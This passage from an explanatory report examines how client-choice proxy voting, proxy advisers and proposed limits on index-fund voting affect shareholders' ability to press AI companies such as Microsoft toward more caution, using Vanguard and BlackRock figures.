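Savers' choices of voting policy do not show that they oppose restraints on AI. The policies on offer have changed since 2023, and so have the people choosing among them. Among people who hold their funds in Vanguard accounts, 38% of those under 30 chose the ESG policy in 2026, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Older people usually have more saved, so their choices carry more weight.

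None of Vanguard's options, or of the 16 outside policies that BlackRock offers institutions, is specifically about AI. BlackRock's include policies for Catholic investors, trade union funds and investors concerned about climate change. A saver who wanted AI companies to test their models more carefully, but disliked ESG proposals in general, would have no suitable option.

### How strong is a divided block?

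Suppose a manager holds 9% of an AI company and clients choose how to vote a third of those shares. The manager still votes 6% as a block. If the clients split their 3% evenly, their votes cancel out, and the shares give the manager's side a lead of 6 points instead of 9.

The last row of the next table assumes instead that clients make the same choices as Vanguard's did in 2026. It counts the Egan-Jones policy as a vote with the board and the ESG policy as a vote for the proposal.

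| Clients' votes | Manager supports an AI proposal | Manager sides with the board |
|---|---|---|
| No voting by choice | 9.0% for, 0% against | 0% for, 9.0% against |
| A third by choice, split evenly | 7.5% for, 1.5% against | 1.5% for, 7.5% against |
| A third by choice, split as at Vanguard | 7.2% for, 1.8% against | 0.4% for, 8.6% against |

With Vanguard's pattern of choices, a manager that wanted to restrain an AI company would lose much more of its influence than one that deferred to the board. Its lead would shrink to about 5 points, compared with about 8 for the deferential manager.

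Client voting could change a result at Microsoft. Vanguard and BlackRock could have carried the 2025 proposal on data centres and human rights by switching the votes on their 1,319 million shares. If clients had voted a third of those shares and split evenly, the shares would have supplied 1,099 million votes in favour. The proposal needed 1,153 million more votes, so it would have failed with 49%. If State Street had also switched, and its clients had voted a third of its shares and split evenly, the proposal would have passed with 54%.

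A board might take the smaller block more seriously because executives can dismiss BlackRock's opposition as the politics of its leaders, but would find that harder if millions of clients had chosen a policy that opposes them. On current figures, though, the clients' choices would mostly support the board. Letting more clients choose how their shares are voted would make the managers' power more legitimate, but on present evidence it would not make AI companies more cautious.

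### Passing the vote to an adviser

Three advisory firms, ISS, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones, supply all of BlackRock's outside voting policies. A client who switches from BlackRock's policy to one of theirs therefore gives the decision to another small group, which has no money at stake in the companies. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), the SEC official in charge of investment management, called these advisers a "small oligopoly" and blamed their rise on the habit of voting every share.

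Proxy advisers are under heavy pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to consider action against them. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating ISS and Glass Lewis over competition, and Florida and Texas have sued both firms. Westcott (2026) reports in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Preview* that Glass Lewis will drop its standard voting policy in 2027 and offer clients customised policies instead.

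Some investors are leaving proxy advisers altogether. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's fund managers now use an in-house AI system to analyse more than 3,000 US annual meetings and recommend votes. AI models will therefore help decide votes at the companies that make them. The change could also hurt small groups that file shareholder proposals about AI. A recommendation from ISS used to reach many investors at once, and without it these groups would have to persuade each investor separately.

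Companies are also collecting standing voting instructions from shareholders. By March 2026, shareholders who together held more than 3% of Exxon's shares had joined its scheme for voting automatically with the board. Crozier and colleagues found only one other company with such a scheme, BigBear.ai, which sells AI software.

### Proposals to limit the managers' votes

Some critics want index funds to lose their votes. Coates objects that this would strengthen the remaining voters, who might be a hedge fund at one company and the executives at another. American Affairs argues that a ban, or a break-up of the managers, would miss the real problem, that corporate law gives votes to funds whose only purpose is to channel savings into an index.

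Under another proposal, which Crozier and colleagues call mirror voting, a fund would have to vote all its shares in proportion to the instructions it receives from its investors. The few investors who give instructions would then decide all of the fund's votes. At Vanguard's 2026 participation rate, each dollar held by those investors would control the votes of about $26.

The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner propose limiting an index fund to one company per industry. If AI counted as an industry, a fund could no longer own both Microsoft and Alphabet. Its investors would no longer have a financial reason to want a slower race between the two, and they would lose much of the diversification they bought the fund for. Coates notes that the rule would only raise the number in his "problem of twelve" to thirty-six or forty-eight.

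He also suggests making the managers disclose what they say to companies, with a delay when the talks are commercially sensitive. The managers would still hold the same blocks of shares, but savers could see whether they had put any real pressure on a company when they met about AI.

*Mass Corporate Governance* proposes letting investors assign their votes to a delegate of their choice. A saver could then pick an organisation that specialises in AI safety, which no current voting menu offers. If savers with 1% of the three managers' Microsoft shares chose the same one, it would have about 16 million votes. That is too few to win a contested vote, but more than twenty times as many as the 56 shareholders behind this year's human rights proposal hold.
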